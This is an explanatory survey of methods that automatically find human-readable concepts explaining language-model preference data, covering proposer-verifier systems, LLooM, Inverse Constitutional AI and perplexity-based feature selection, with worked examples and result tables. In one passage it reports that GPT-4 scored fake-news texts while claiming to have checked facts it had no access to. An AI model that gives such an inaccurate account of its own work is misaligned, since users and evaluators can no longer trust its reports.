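# Discovering specific, human-readable concepts in language model outputs and preference data

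## What a concept is and how automatic discovery works

Concept discovery is the automatic search for properties, stated in plain words, that distinguish one group of texts from another. In work on language models, researchers mostly apply it to preference data, or records of which of two responses to the same prompt was preferred. Developers use these records to train and rank models, often without a clear idea of why some responses were preferred. A discovery method analyses the records and returns possible explanations, for example that the people who made the choices in one dataset favour bulleted lists or dislike clarifying questions.

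A language model that is given the records and asked why the winning responses won tends to give the same few broad answers, such as "helpfulness" and "clarity", whatever the records contain. Much of the research since 2022 has aimed to get narrower and more varied answers, and to test whether they predict choices any better.

### Preference pairs and their labels

The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response won. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) write it as (p, r_A, r_B, y), where y is 1 if r_A won and 0 if r_B did. They treat the prompt, the responses and the label as the products of successive steps, and the responses limit what the labels can reveal. If both responses to every travel question name the same famous sights, collecting more labels won't show whether people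 like obscure ones.

In an invented example, a user writes, "I have four days in Lisbon in October. What should I see?" Response A suggests the ferry across the river to Cacilhas and the converted warehouses of Marvila. Response B suggests Belém Tower, the Jerónimos Monastery and a ride on tram 28. The user picks A, so y is 1.

Labels come from people, judges or reward models. The people may be paid annotators or ordinary users, and sometimes they don't know they are labeling. For example, *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) took pairs of replies about travel, food and law from Reddit and used upvotes in place of explicit choices. The winning reply needed at least 15 upvotes and at least twice as many as the losing one. It also had to come later in the thread than the losing reply and be of similar length.

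A judge is a language model used to decide which of two responses is better. Judges are cheap and fast, but they have quirks. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, for example, the verdict changed with the order of the two responses in 10 to 30 percent of cases. A reward model is trained to score each response, and the higher score predicts which response is preferred. Developers use these scores to train other models, but the scores don't show why one response earned more than another.

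These sources can disagree badly. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) found that judges and people agreed on roughly 70 percent of general-purpose pairs. On Reddit pairs about academic and legal advice, the one judge they tested agreed with the Reddit votes only about 30 percent of the time, which is below the 50 percent expected by chance. A concept that explains preferences therefore explains the preferences of particular people or a particular model, and results for a judge need a separate check before they are applied to people.

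### Discovered concepts and fixed lists

A concept is a property of a response, stated in words, that a reader can check for in a new response. For example, "recommends places off the usual tourist route" is a concept, and "more helpful" at least has the form of one.

"More helpful" is a generic concept because it fits almost any prompt, and language models propose it whatever the data. The tourist-route concept is more specific, since it describes a narrower property that is irrelevant to a question about a Python error. Specificity is a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Calderon and colleagues studied eight domains and called a concept shared if their discovery step found it in at least four, and specific otherwise. They counted the domains in which a language model mentions a concept, which may differ from the number in which the concept affects anyone's choice.

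In most earlier work, researchers listed concepts in advance (such as politeness, factual accuracy and length), scored responses on each one and tested which were associated with the labels. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, point out that language-model evaluation still usually works this way, with criteria that come from the prompt, a published taxonomy or the user's own rubric. A fixed list makes results comparable across datasets, and every item is a hypothesis stated before looking at the data. But it cannot identify a concept that nobody put on it. This limitation matters most in specialised domains, where researchers have the weakest intuitions about what readers value.

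Automatic discovery derives the list of concepts from the data. A concept derived from a few pairs will naturally fit those pairs, so it must be checked on others. Calderon and colleagues therefore split the 800 pairs in each domain, using 400 to find concepts and the other 400 to fit and test the model of preferences.

### From examples to weights

Methods that work by prompting differ in detail but follow the same general steps. Related work such as *From Weights to Words* (2026), which is about everyday choices, also follows these steps.

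Researchers first give some labeled pairs to a proposer, the language model that suggests candidate concepts, and ask it what could explain the choices. Calderon and colleagues put five examples in each prompt and asked for ten concepts, each with a one-sentence description. They told the proposer not to combine two ideas under one name, so it should write "Structure" rather than "Structure and Organization". They grouped examples on similar subjects where they could, reasoning that five travel questions together are more likely to bring out a travel concept. A proposer shown the Lisbon pair with other travel pairs might return "Helpfulness: a good response gives the user practical suggestions" and "Off-route places: a good response recommends places off the usual tourist route".

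The researchers repeat this over many batches and pool the candidates, which soon include many near-duplicates. Other travel batches might add "usefulness", "hidden gems" and "local character", along with "helpfulness" again. Proposers suggest "helpfulness" so often that some researchers now tell them to avoid it.

The next step is to merge duplicates. "Hidden gems" and "off-route places" should become one concept. "Local character" is a harder case, because a famous café can have it too. Calderon and colleagues used word stems to flag possible duplicates, then had a language model decide whether to merge them. "Helpfulness" and "usefulness" share no stem, so this method would not flag them, and both appear in the final results. When two concepts did match, the researchers kept the more frequent one, giving priority to concepts found in more domains. This is reasonable, though it probably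 favours broad names over narrow ones.

Text embeddings often help at this stage. An embedding is a list of numbers (1,536 of them in the OpenAI model that Movva and colleagues used) that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings, such as two wordings of one concept, get similar lists. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives a numerical record of how the two responses differ. Some methods use a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to break that record into a few recurring features, which a language model then names.

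Once the concepts are listed, a language model scores the responses on each one. It can compare the two responses directly, giving +1 if the first fits the concept better, −1 if the second does and 0 if neither does. Or it can rate each response separately, on a scale of 1 to 7 in Calderon and colleagues' version, and the score is the difference between the ratings. In the Lisbon pair, A might get 6 and B 1 on off-route places, a difference of 5, while on helpfulness they might get 6 and 5, a difference of 1. Direct comparison would give +1 on both concepts, without showing that the difference is larger on off-route places.

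Scoring is partly subjective. When six people made 400 such comparisons each for Calderon and colleagues, their average agreement was 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's agreement with the majority of the six was 0.33. Some of this disagreement must come from the concepts themselves, since readers can check a guidebook to see whether Marvila is off the tourist route but have no similar reference for helpfulness.

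The last step fits a simple model of the preferences, nearly always a logistic regression. Logistic regression gives each concept a weight, multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the scores, and the w's are the weights, fitted so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A positive weight means the concept is associated with winning.

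Suppose a fit on many travel pairs gives "more helpful" a weight of 1.2 and "off-route places" a weight of 0.4. The Lisbon pair scores +1 on both, so its weighted sum is 1.6 and the model gives A an 83 percent chance of winning. Weights are hard to interpret, so researchers often report a change in win rate, which is the difference a concept makes to a response's predicted chance of winning when other stated factors are held fixed. If the two answers tie on helpfulness, moving the off-route score from −1 to +1 raises A's chance from 40 to 60 percent, a change of 20 points. Movva and colleagues average such differences over a dataset and hold the difference in word count fixed, because length alone influences many choices.

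None of this establishes causes. If answers about obscure districts also tend to be livelier, the weight on "off-route places" may partly reflect their liveliness. The model is also linear, so it misses a concept that helps up to a point and then hurts.

### Frequency, breadth, prediction and overlap

It is easy to confuse how often a concept applies, how broad it is, how well it predicts preferences and how much it overlaps with other concepts. Figures from Movva and colleagues allow a simple comparison of how often concepts apply and how well they predict preferences. LMArena, in the table below, collects votes from users who compare chatbots. Community Alignment and PRISM collect data from annotators asked to start conversations about values.

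| Concept | Dataset | How often it occurs | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats with headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | 45% | +19 |
| Refuses the request | LMArena | 16% | −31 |
| Emphasises sustainable options | Community Alignment | 13% | −34 |
| Recommends off-the-beaten-path options | Community Alignment | 13% | −7 |
| Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences | Community Alignment | 12% | +1 |
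| Gives substantive information on abortion | PRISM | 4% | +11 |

The three Community Alignment concepts are about equally common, but their effects range from almost zero to 34 points. One of them is a real counterpart of the Lisbon example, but with the opposite effect. These annotators slightly disliked off-the-beaten-path suggestions. A single pair can suggest a concept, but learning even the direction of its effect requires many pairs.

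Frequency is also a poor guide to breadth. Formatting with headings and bold type occurs in nearly half of the LMArena data, yet it is a narrow property that anyone can easily check. A broad concept such as "clarity" applies to every travel answer, but it cannot distinguish between two answers that are equally clear.

A concept's predictive value can mean the size of its effect where it occurs or its contribution to accuracy across the whole dataset. The abortion concept shifts the predicted win rate by 11 points where it occurs, but it occurs in only 4 percent of the data. A method that ranks concepts by effect size may put it near the top, while one that ranks them by their contribution to overall accuracy will tend to rank it low. Both rankings are valid, and much of the apparent disagreement about whether specific concepts "matter" could come from confusing the two measures.

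Overlap, or redundancy, is a property of a set of concepts. "Helpful", "useful" and "practical" may each predict the label well, but all three together may predict it little better than any one of them. The number of effective dimensions estimates how many uncorrelated properties a set of scores measures. Sixteen unrelated scores have 16 effective dimensions, and sixteen copies of one score have 1. Arnaudo and colleagues had a language model propose sixteen features of persuasive replies from only a description of the task. These features had about four effective dimensions, while equally large sets found by comparing actual replies had between six and eight. The features proposed without data were among the best predictors when only a few were used, but predictions stopped improving as more were added.

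### Why "helpfulness" predicts so much and explains so little

"Helpfulness" often passes the usual test of a concept, which is whether it predicts the preference label, but it explains little because it nearly duplicates that label. Calderon and colleagues defined a high score as a response that is "beneficial and actionable for the user". A model that scores two answers by that definition is doing almost the same task as a judge that picks the better one. Saying that the user chose A because it left out the famous landmarks is more informative than saying that A was more helpful, since the claim about landmarks could turn out to be false and a writer could act on it.

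A near-copy of the label also distorts the weights of the other concepts. Suppose A seemed helpful because of its off-route suggestions. Fitted alone, "off-route places" might have a weight of 0.9, worth 42 points of win rate. Once "more helpful" is added to the regression, it accounts for most of that effect, and the off-route weight drops to the 0.4 of the earlier example, or 20 points. The lower figure is correct for answers that are equally helpful, but a reader who takes it for the whole effect will conclude that off-route suggestions hardly matter, when in this invented case they were the reason for the choice.

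The charge of circularity is strongest when language models do both the scoring and the judging. In Calderon and colleagues' results, the ten shared concepts with the largest weights for GPT-4o as a judge include "Helpfulness" and "Usefulness". Neither is in the top ten for people, which includes "Clarity", "Confidence" and "Authority". Calderon and colleagues suggest that the model judges' ranking reflects alignment training, which rewards helpfulness. The scoring and judging models may also apply the word "helpfulness" in the same way.

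The concept "helpful" still has some meaning. Movva and colleagues found that on Reddit, replies offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance had a predicted win rate 10 points higher. If "helpful" means practical, those readers often preferred the less helpful reply.

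## The first automatic proposers, 2022 to 2024

From 2022, language models could propose concepts, but many researchers studying preferences still wrote their own lists. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used 29 properties in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, drawing on criteria from earlier studies. Twenty-one, such as "clear", "friendly" and "lengthy", apply to almost any response, and three count minor, moderate and severe errors. The other five apply only to certain prompts. "Support stances", for example, matters only if the user has expressed an opinion, as users did in 388 of the prompts.

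Li and colleagues took 5,240 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, the site later called LMArena, and sorted them into ten kinds of task plus unsafe requests. GPT-4-Turbo rated each response from 0 to 3 on most properties. They reduced each pair of ratings to +1, 0 or −1 and fitted a separate logistic regression for each kind of task, first to the users' votes and then to the choices of 32 language models. Most of the regressions were about 80 percent accurate.

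Researchers can learn a good deal from a list like this. All else equal, a response with fewer severe errors had a 63 percent chance of being preferred by people and a 76 percent chance of being preferred by GPT-4-Turbo. People disliked responses that admitted the model's limits, especially on unsafe requests. When a prompt expressed an opinion, agreement with it was the property people liked most. The researchers could find this fairly specific result only because they had anticipated the condition and fitted those prompts separately.

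They also tested whether the properties could change verdicts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo, they told GPT-4-Turbo to aim for the three properties that the judge liked most. Its win rate rose from 50 to 82 percent when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, but only to 51 percent when GPT-4-Turbo was. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, aiming for the three least-liked properties cut the win rate to 22 percent. With human judges, on a subset of 80 prompts, the liked properties brought no gain and the disliked ones cut the win rate to 35 percent. The properties therefore affected choices, though the disliked ones lowered win rates more reliably than the liked ones raised them.

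The list cannot capture anything more specific than its entries. In the Lisbon example, the nearest property is probably "novel". Response A would score +1 on it, but the analysis could not show that the response was novel because it avoided the famous sights. Li and colleagues called designing the properties and prompts laborious and suggested automatic discovery as an improvement. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) has the same limitation, because researchers also chose its factors, such as fluency and length. By 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues could compare people with judges without such a list. One feature they discovered was fulfilling a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing it, and its effect on win rate was about four points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people. This agrees with the earlier finding about unsafe requests.

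### Proposing and verifying

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduced a two-part design for finding descriptions that are true more often of one collection of texts than of another. One model proposes descriptions after reading a few texts, and another checks them on many more. Later methods kept this design.

The proposer was GPT-3, which could read only five texts from each collection at a time. It completed a sentence that began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", and the researchers cut off its answer at the first comma or full stop so that it made a single claim. Five random texts may not show the difference if the collections overlap, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the collections apart. They drew examples from the 5 percent of texts it classified most confidently, then from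 the top 20 percent, then from all of them. Ten sets of examples at each level and two answers per set produced 60 candidates.

The verifier was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. It read one text from each collection and answered whether the description fitted the second collection's text better, then answered again with the two texts swapped. If V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score of a description s on one pair is

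½ (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

where x₁ comes from the second collection and x₀ from the first. The average over 400 random pairs is 1 for a description that separates the collections perfectly and 0.5 for a useless one. The system returned the five descriptions with the highest averages. Zhong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models, or trained them further, on 302 descriptions with example texts that crowdworkers had checked.

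The researchers tested their systems on 54 classification datasets whose positive class a person had already described. They rated each system's five answers without knowing which system had produced them, and counted a success if the best answer meant the same as the human description, or nearly the same. A smaller GPT-3 with no verifier and no fine-tuning succeeded on 7 percent of datasets. Adding the verifier raised this to 31 percent, then fine-tuning raised it to 61 percent, and the largest GPT-3 reached 76 percent. These models are long obsolete, but the gain from verification is still interesting because it came without any improvement in the proposer.

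The design filters out generic concepts that are equally common in both collections. If each text either has a property or lacks it, and the verifier makes no mistakes, the average score is 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)/2, where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of texts in each collection that have the property. "Is written in clear English" might be true of 95 percent of both collections, so it would score 0.5 and be dropped.

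If the two collections are winning and losing responses, the description "more helpful" would score well because it fits the winners much more often. The ranking also favours frequent differences. A property of 60 percent of winners and 40 percent of losers scores 0.60, while a property of 4 percent of winners and no losers scores only 0.52. A system that keeps five descriptions will probably drop the second, even though it fits only winning responses.

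Zhong and colleagues did not measure how generic their descriptions were, and their test slightly favoured broad ones. If the human description was "is about sports", the narrower answer "is about sports team" counted as close but not as a full match. Individual cases give better evidence of specificity. Several research groups had used one dataset to test whether models recognise subjective writing. The system described the dataset's two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films, which matches where the dataset's creators had found the sentences. For a spam dataset, the system reported that spam has more hyperlinks. The researchers then tested a classifier trained on that dataset with ten of their own messages. It marked all ten as spam when they contained links and none when the links were removed.

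### Stating a goal

The follow-up by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, raises a problem similar to the one with "more helpful". Suppose a researcher wants to know how the writing style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones. A test that checks only whether a description is true would accept "achieves higher scores", which is true of the first group by definition but doesn't describe style.

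The researchers therefore judged each description on two criteria, validity and relevance. Validity is the share of texts in one collection that fit the description minus the share in the other. Relevance is a rating from 0 to 2 of how directly the description serves a stated goal, such as "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B". The proposer's prompt included the goal and the sample texts. After the proposer suggested 60 candidates, a smaller model estimated the validity of each, and the system discarded any for which the difference between the collections was not significant at the 0.001 level.

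The first test, SynD5, had 300 pairs of artificial collections that differed in two ways, only one of which was relevant to the goal. For example, if the goal was to find a difference in topic, one collection might be mostly about sport and in English, and the other mostly about art and in French. The table gives the share of problems on which each version found the right difference.

| Proposer | Neither goal nor verifier | Verifier only | Goal only | Both |
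|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 15% | 8% | 27% |

This test builds in part of the goal's benefit, since a proposer without the goal cannot know which difference counts. The second test is more informative. Zhong and colleagues had collected 675 real problems from fields such as business, politics and health. They rated 400 candidate descriptions for 100 of these problems without knowing which candidates came from prompts with a goal. They rated 79 percent of the candidates produced with a goal as directly relevant and 12 percent as irrelevant, compared with 52 and 32 percent of those produced without one.

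However, a goal excludes generic concepts only if it is narrow, because a generic concept can still be relevant to a broad goal. For the Lisbon data, "more helpful" would be a poor answer to "Find out which kinds of places users want recommended" but a relevant answer to "Find out why users preferred these responses". A researcher who can write the first goal already knows roughly where to look, and people who turn to automatic discovery often don't.

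The researchers acknowledged that the measures also didn't reward variety. On airline reviews, for example, the system returned one description about rude and unprofessional staff and another about "rude and unhelpful" staff. It produced 3,296 descriptions on the real problems, far too many to check by hand. The researchers selected 21 that were relevant and likely to be confirmed, and 13 of these passed a test with human raters that allowed for about one false finding in ten. One was that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline. The model estimated this difference at 38 points, compared with 16 from the human raters. Its estimates were also higher for the other four findings that the researchers described in detail, so they were more useful for ranking candidates than for judging the size of a difference.

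In 2024, two methods applied similar ideas directly to language-model data. Inverse Constitutional AI turns preference pairs into written principles, and VibeCheck names differences between two models' outputs.

### Looking for concepts in the errors

Both propose-and-verify systems drew their candidates independently, so later candidates could repeat earlier ones. In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose concepts one at a time instead. Their system is a concept bottleneck, which means it predicts a label, such as a review's star rating, only from scores on a short list of concepts.

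The paper illustrates the idea with two restaurant reviews that both praise the food and the atmosphere. One gives five stars, while the other also complains about a limited menu and gives three. If the only concepts so far are "Food Quality" and "Atmosphere", the reviews have identical scores, so the model has to predict the same rating for both. A proposer that reads the reviews side by side has a good chance of suggesting "Menu Variety".

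Each round starts from training texts that have similar scores on the current concepts but large prediction errors. GPT-4 reads some of these texts, along with the existing concepts, and proposes a new concept. A second prompt fixes faults such as an ambiguous question. The researchers then refit the model with the new concept, which they keep only if predictions improve by a set margin on a random subset of 100 training texts. They run 30 rounds for each dataset.

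This steers the proposer away from what it has already covered. Once "helpfulness" is in the set, "usefulness" should add little, and the remaining errors are ones that helpfulness can't explain. But "helpfulness" can still enter in the first round, and the test for keeping concepts favours a near-copy of the label. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, adding "Customer Recommendation" reduced the error sharply, while adding "Mention of Overpricing" hardly changed it. Whether a customer recommends a business is very close to their star rating. This is an early case of a broad concept predicting better than a specific one, although the gain from any concept depends on which others are already in the set.

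Ludan and colleagues measured overlap. Three of them inspected the concepts found for six datasets and judged that, on average, 25 percent were redundant, 15 percent gave away the label, and 1 percent were irrelevant. That is a lot of redundancy given that the prompt listed the existing concepts. Some duplicates may have been kept by chance, since 100 texts give a noisy estimate of a small improvement. The main results include no comparison with random examples or with a prompt that omits the earlier concepts, so it is unclear how much selecting the examples or listing the earlier concepts helped.

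Predictions based on the concepts averaged 90 percent accuracy on three sentiment classification datasets, the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On six other datasets they averaged 75 percent, compared with 82 percent for the fine-tuned model, and the gap was largest on fake news. Part of the problem there was how GPT-4 scored the concepts. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's scores on restaurant reviews but only 0.31 on fake news, where its responses included claims of checking facts even though it had no access to outside sources.

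Cost also limited the method. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), it was restricted to about 250 texts per dataset because each text required repeated GPT-4 queries. That paper extends concept bottlenecks to larger datasets and to text generation. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) bases predictions only on the similarity between texts and concepts, so that it can work with very few labeled examples.

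### Concept induction with LLooM

In *Concept Induction*, Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) explicitly aimed to avoid generic concepts. When they asked GPT-4 directly for patterns in a set of posts, it tended to give broad answers like "feminist-related", where an analyst would want "men's critiques of feminism". Their system, LLooM, tries to prevent this by changing what the proposer reads.

LLooM first uses a language model to pick out quotes from each text and condense them into two to four short bullet points. It then groups the bullet points by the similarity of their embeddings, so a single text can contribute to several groups. For each group, LLooM prompts the proposer to find patterns that some of the items share, and the one or two items that best show each pattern. It doesn't prompt for a name for the whole group, because a name that has to cover every item in a messy group is usually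 vague. The proposer also writes a question for testing each concept on new texts, and another model uses the question to score the full dataset.

LLooM can then run another round, looking for more concepts in the texts that match no concept or only "generic" ones, which Lam and colleagues define as concepts that fit at least half the dataset. The idea is sensible, but frequency is a rough test of whether a concept is generic. "Mentions Belém Tower" could easily fit more than half of a set of answers about Lisbon, even though it is a specific concept. The generic concepts also stay in the final set, because later rounds only add to it.

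More importantly, Lam and colleagues hardly tested this feature. Their four example analyses used a single round, and their benchmark tests followed the same procedure, so the benchmarks measure the effect of condensing and grouping. LLooM recovered 74 percent of the topics that people had assigned to a set of US Congressional bills, against 56 percent for GPT-4 Turbo given the documents directly. The two were about equal on Wikipedia articles, which GPT-4 may have seen in training together with their topics. But topics such as "Education" and "Health" are broad, so LLooM's success in recovering them is weak evidence that it finds specific ones. LLooM also beat the other methods by at least 16 points on concepts that the researchers classed as nuanced. This result is more relevant, and it comes closer to measuring the problem directly than anything in the other three studies of automatic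 proposers.

One of the example analyses shows how LLooM's concepts can overlap. LLooM produced 20 concepts from a random sample of up to 200 posts, drawn from 496 about feminism. A researcher merged these concepts into 10 groups to compare them with the results of BERTopic, an earlier method that clusters texts by their embeddings and describes each cluster with keywords. Six of the 20 concepts concerned feminism or feminists. Some of these were distinct, such as "Criticism of feminism" and "Recognition of feminist intelligence", but the 20 also included both "Gender inequality" and "Gender inequality and discrimination".

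In a small user evaluation, Lam and colleagues gave LLooM to the researchers who had originally studied two of the datasets. For a set of political posts, it suggested the concept of attacks on the other party's stances, which the researchers had not noticed. Users also refined the concepts themselves. One narrowed "Policy-related" to posts that blamed a policy for a crisis, and another added "Social distrust" from knowledge of the field. LLooM lets users edit, split and merge concepts, so the final concepts are partly their own work.

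LLooM describes a single collection of texts without using preference labels, so it can't show which of its concepts matter to a choice. The methods of Calderon and colleagues and of Movva and colleagues, which use the labels, have since replaced it for preference data.

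## From preference pairs to written principles, 2024 to early 2025

A proposer that reads a few thousand preference pairs can produce thousands of concepts, and researchers have to decide which few to keep. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, they tried three tests: whether a concept helps a language model reproduce the labels, whether it helps a model reproduce the texts, and how often it occurs. The choice of test strongly affects whether specific concepts are kept.

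### Turning labels into a constitution

In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model follows it when judging responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They start from the judgments and look for the constitution c that best reproduces them:

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

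Here p_o is the original set of choices, p_M(c) is the set of choices model M makes when it follows c, and n is the maximum number of principles, usually five. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets match. The researchers can't try every possible list, so they approximate the best one in five steps, which the Lisbon pair can illustrate.

First, the proposer reads a single pair with its label and suggests rules of at most ten words, each beginning "Select the response that". It does this twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt claiming that the annotator was looking for bad responses. The researchers used two prompts because they found it hard to get both positive and negative rules from one. For the Lisbon pair, the proposals might include "suggests places off the tourist route" and "gives more useful travel advice".

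Second, the researchers embed every proposal and use k-means to group proposals whose embeddings are close together. Third, they keep one randomly chosen principle from each cluster. Fourth, a model reads each training pair with the remaining principles and records which response each principle favours, or that the principle doesn't apply. Fifth, the researchers drop principles that don't help reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10 percent of pairs. They rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and the top n become the constitution.

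### How a specific principle drops out

Each cluster is represented by one of its principles, drawn at random, instead of a summary written by a model. Clustering therefore never rewrites a specific principle as a broad one, but it can drop the specific one and keep a broad one. Suppose the off-route principle lands in a cluster with four wordings of "gives useful travel advice". It has a one in five chance of being drawn; otherwise, a broad principle is tested in its place. The draw can also pick an odd remark about one pair to represent a common idea. Findeis and colleagues warn that if there are too few clusters, good principles may never be tested.

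Some vague wordings reach the final lists. One of the researchers' artificial datasets followed the rule that lemon ice cream is better than raspberry, but its constitutions included "offers a citrus flavor option" and "suggests a tangy treat for refreshment". The proposer could have failed to mention lemon, or the random draw could have left out a wording that did.

The researchers set the 10 percent floor in the last step to remove principles too specific to generalise. If travel questions make up 5 percent of a dataset, a principle that applies only to travel cannot pass, however well it predicts choices on those questions. A concept as rare as the one about abortion that Movva and colleagues found in 4 percent of PRISM would also fail.

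Ranking principles by correct minus incorrect votes also favours those that apply broadly. In a search for biases, the researchers generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out those that looked like biases, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. The table shows five of them. Net votes are calculated from the two preceding columns, and a figure below 50 percent correct means that annotators tended to choose the response the principle would reject.

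| Select the response that… | Applies to (PRISM) | Correct where it applies (PRISM) | Net correct votes per 100 pairs (PRISM) | Correct where it applies (Chatbot Arena) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 97% | 58% | +15 | 57% |
| has a numbered list | 18% | 72% | +8 | 62% |
| puts neutrality before information | 46% | 58% | +7 | 41% |
| takes a definite stance without nuance | 31% | 49% | −1 | 57% |
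| is too general and vague | 23% | 26% | −11 | 27% |

On PRISM, the list principle is right 72 percent of the time where it applies, and the length principle only 58 percent. But the length principle ranks well above the list principle because it applies to nearly every pair. A ranking by overall contribution can therefore miss principles that matter in a small part of the data. Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of social or cultural biases, and they suggest this is likely due to small datasets and the focus on broadly applicable principles.

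### What agreement with the labels shows

The researchers compared a judge that followed a constitution with one that simply picked the better response. The artificial datasets had 30 pairs each, and the researchers tested each constitution on the same pairs used to generate it. For AlpacaEval, they used 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them. All figures are averages over six runs.

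| Data | Agreement without a constitution | Agreement with one |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers win | 100% | 92% |
| The same data with the labels reversed | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval, original labels | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed labels | 27% | 66% |

The constitutions helped a great deal when the labels went against the model's own preferences, but didn't help when the labels already matched them. On the original AlpacaEval labels, the researchers also tested a judge that wrote its own principles for each pair without seeing any labels, a procedure adapted from PopAlign. It wrote principles such as "accurate, relevant, and provide clear and practical information" and agreed with people 69 percent of the time, about as often as the judge with a constitution. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that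 principles came from the data when people and models share the same general preferences, as they usually do for generic concepts.

Even agreement with the reversed labels may overstate how well the principles explain the preferences. The researchers suggest that a few contrary principles could push the model into an "opposite persona", so that it goes against its usual preferences, and agreement rises, even on pairs that no principle covers.

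Testing the principles mattered. When the researchers skipped testing and filtering and drew principles at random from the clusters, agreement on the reversed AlpacaEval labels fell from 66 to 41 percent. This fits what Zhong and colleagues found about verifiers in 2022. Skipping deduplication had no consistent effect, and neither did showing the proposer five pairs at once, which raised agreement on two datasets and lowered it on two. Researchers have since compared the method directly with one that uses a sparse autoencoder.

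Findeis and colleagues made one attempt to get specific principles. They built constitutions for two individual Chatbot Arena users, one with 9 labeled pairs and one with 12. They told the proposer to avoid generic rules like "select the more useful sample" and to write conditional rules of the form "select x over y if z". None of the published examples has that form. One constitution for the first user includes "provides context about the word 'plagiarism'", which is specific but probably useful for only one conversation. Another for the same user opens with a generic rule despite the instruction, "provides a detailed and clear explanation". Agreement rose from 83 to 93 percent for one user and from 89 to 94 percent for the other, but with so few pairs, each gain amounts to about one pair or less. The researchers held back no pairs for testing.

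A principle broad enough to apply to almost any response can still be informative if people disagree about it. In PRISM, participants born in one region had ranked the model Mistral-7B unusually high. The researchers built a constitution from 30 pairs in which these participants preferred Mistral-7B, and its main theme was conciseness. The constitution raised the judge's agreement with that group from 58 to 77 percent on those same pairs. When the judge applied it to a group from another region, whose own constitutions often included a preference for more detail, agreement fell from 57 to 38 percent. A principle favoring helpfulness probably would not separate the two groups this way.

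### Choosing features by reconstruction

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) choose features without using labels. GPT-4o compares each text with five random others and proposes five features that set it apart. The researchers cluster these proposals and draw one from each cluster, as in Inverse Constitutional AI, but they use as many clusters as there are texts. GPT-4o then judges whether each remaining feature is true of each text, and the researchers drop features that are true of fewer than 5 percent of the texts.

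The new part is the selection step, which uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose between at each point, so lower is better. The researchers look for a set of features φ that gives a low value of

PPL(D | φ) = (1/N) Σ PPL(xₙ | φ(xₙ))

where D is the dataset, N is the number of texts in it, and φ(xₙ) lists the features in the set that are true of text xₙ. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct receives that list in its prompt, and the researchers measure how well it predicts the text. They start with no features, try each candidate, add the one that lowers average perplexity the most, and repeat. They stop when they have enough features or when no candidate helps.

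In the Lisbon example, a model that has seen only the question will assign a high probability to Belém Tower and a low one to Response A's ferry to Cacilhas. If the prompt adds that the response suggests places off the tourist route, Cacilhas should become more likely. Adding that the response is helpful should change little, because helpful responses were already likely.

A feature that is true of every text should add nothing, for a reason that Bayes' rule makes clear:

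P(x | F) = P(F | x) P(x) / P(F)

If F is true of every text, P(F | x) and P(F) are both 1, so the probability of each text stays the same. If F is true of a tenth of the texts, P(F) is 0.1, and each text that has F becomes ten times as likely. The prompt mentions a feature only where it is true, so a feature true of a share p of the texts raises the average log probability by p × ln(1/p). This increase is 0 for a universal feature, 0.05 for one true of 95 percent of texts, 0.37 for one true of 37 percent, and 0.15 for one true of 5 percent. An ideal version of this test would therefore reject universal features and favour those true of about a third of the texts.

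This argument assumes that the model's predictions already reflect what the dataset's texts are like. Llama's don't, so a universal feature can still improve them by describing the kind of text in the dataset. The 50 features chosen for a dataset of Reddit replies include "includes punctuation marks", which must be true of nearly all of them. The 50 for a set of chatbot responses include "lacks detailed descriptions of olive oil benefits", which is true of almost any response despite its narrow wording. It probably arose because one of the texts used for comparison was about olive oil. Researchers therefore can't judge how specific a feature is from its wording alone.

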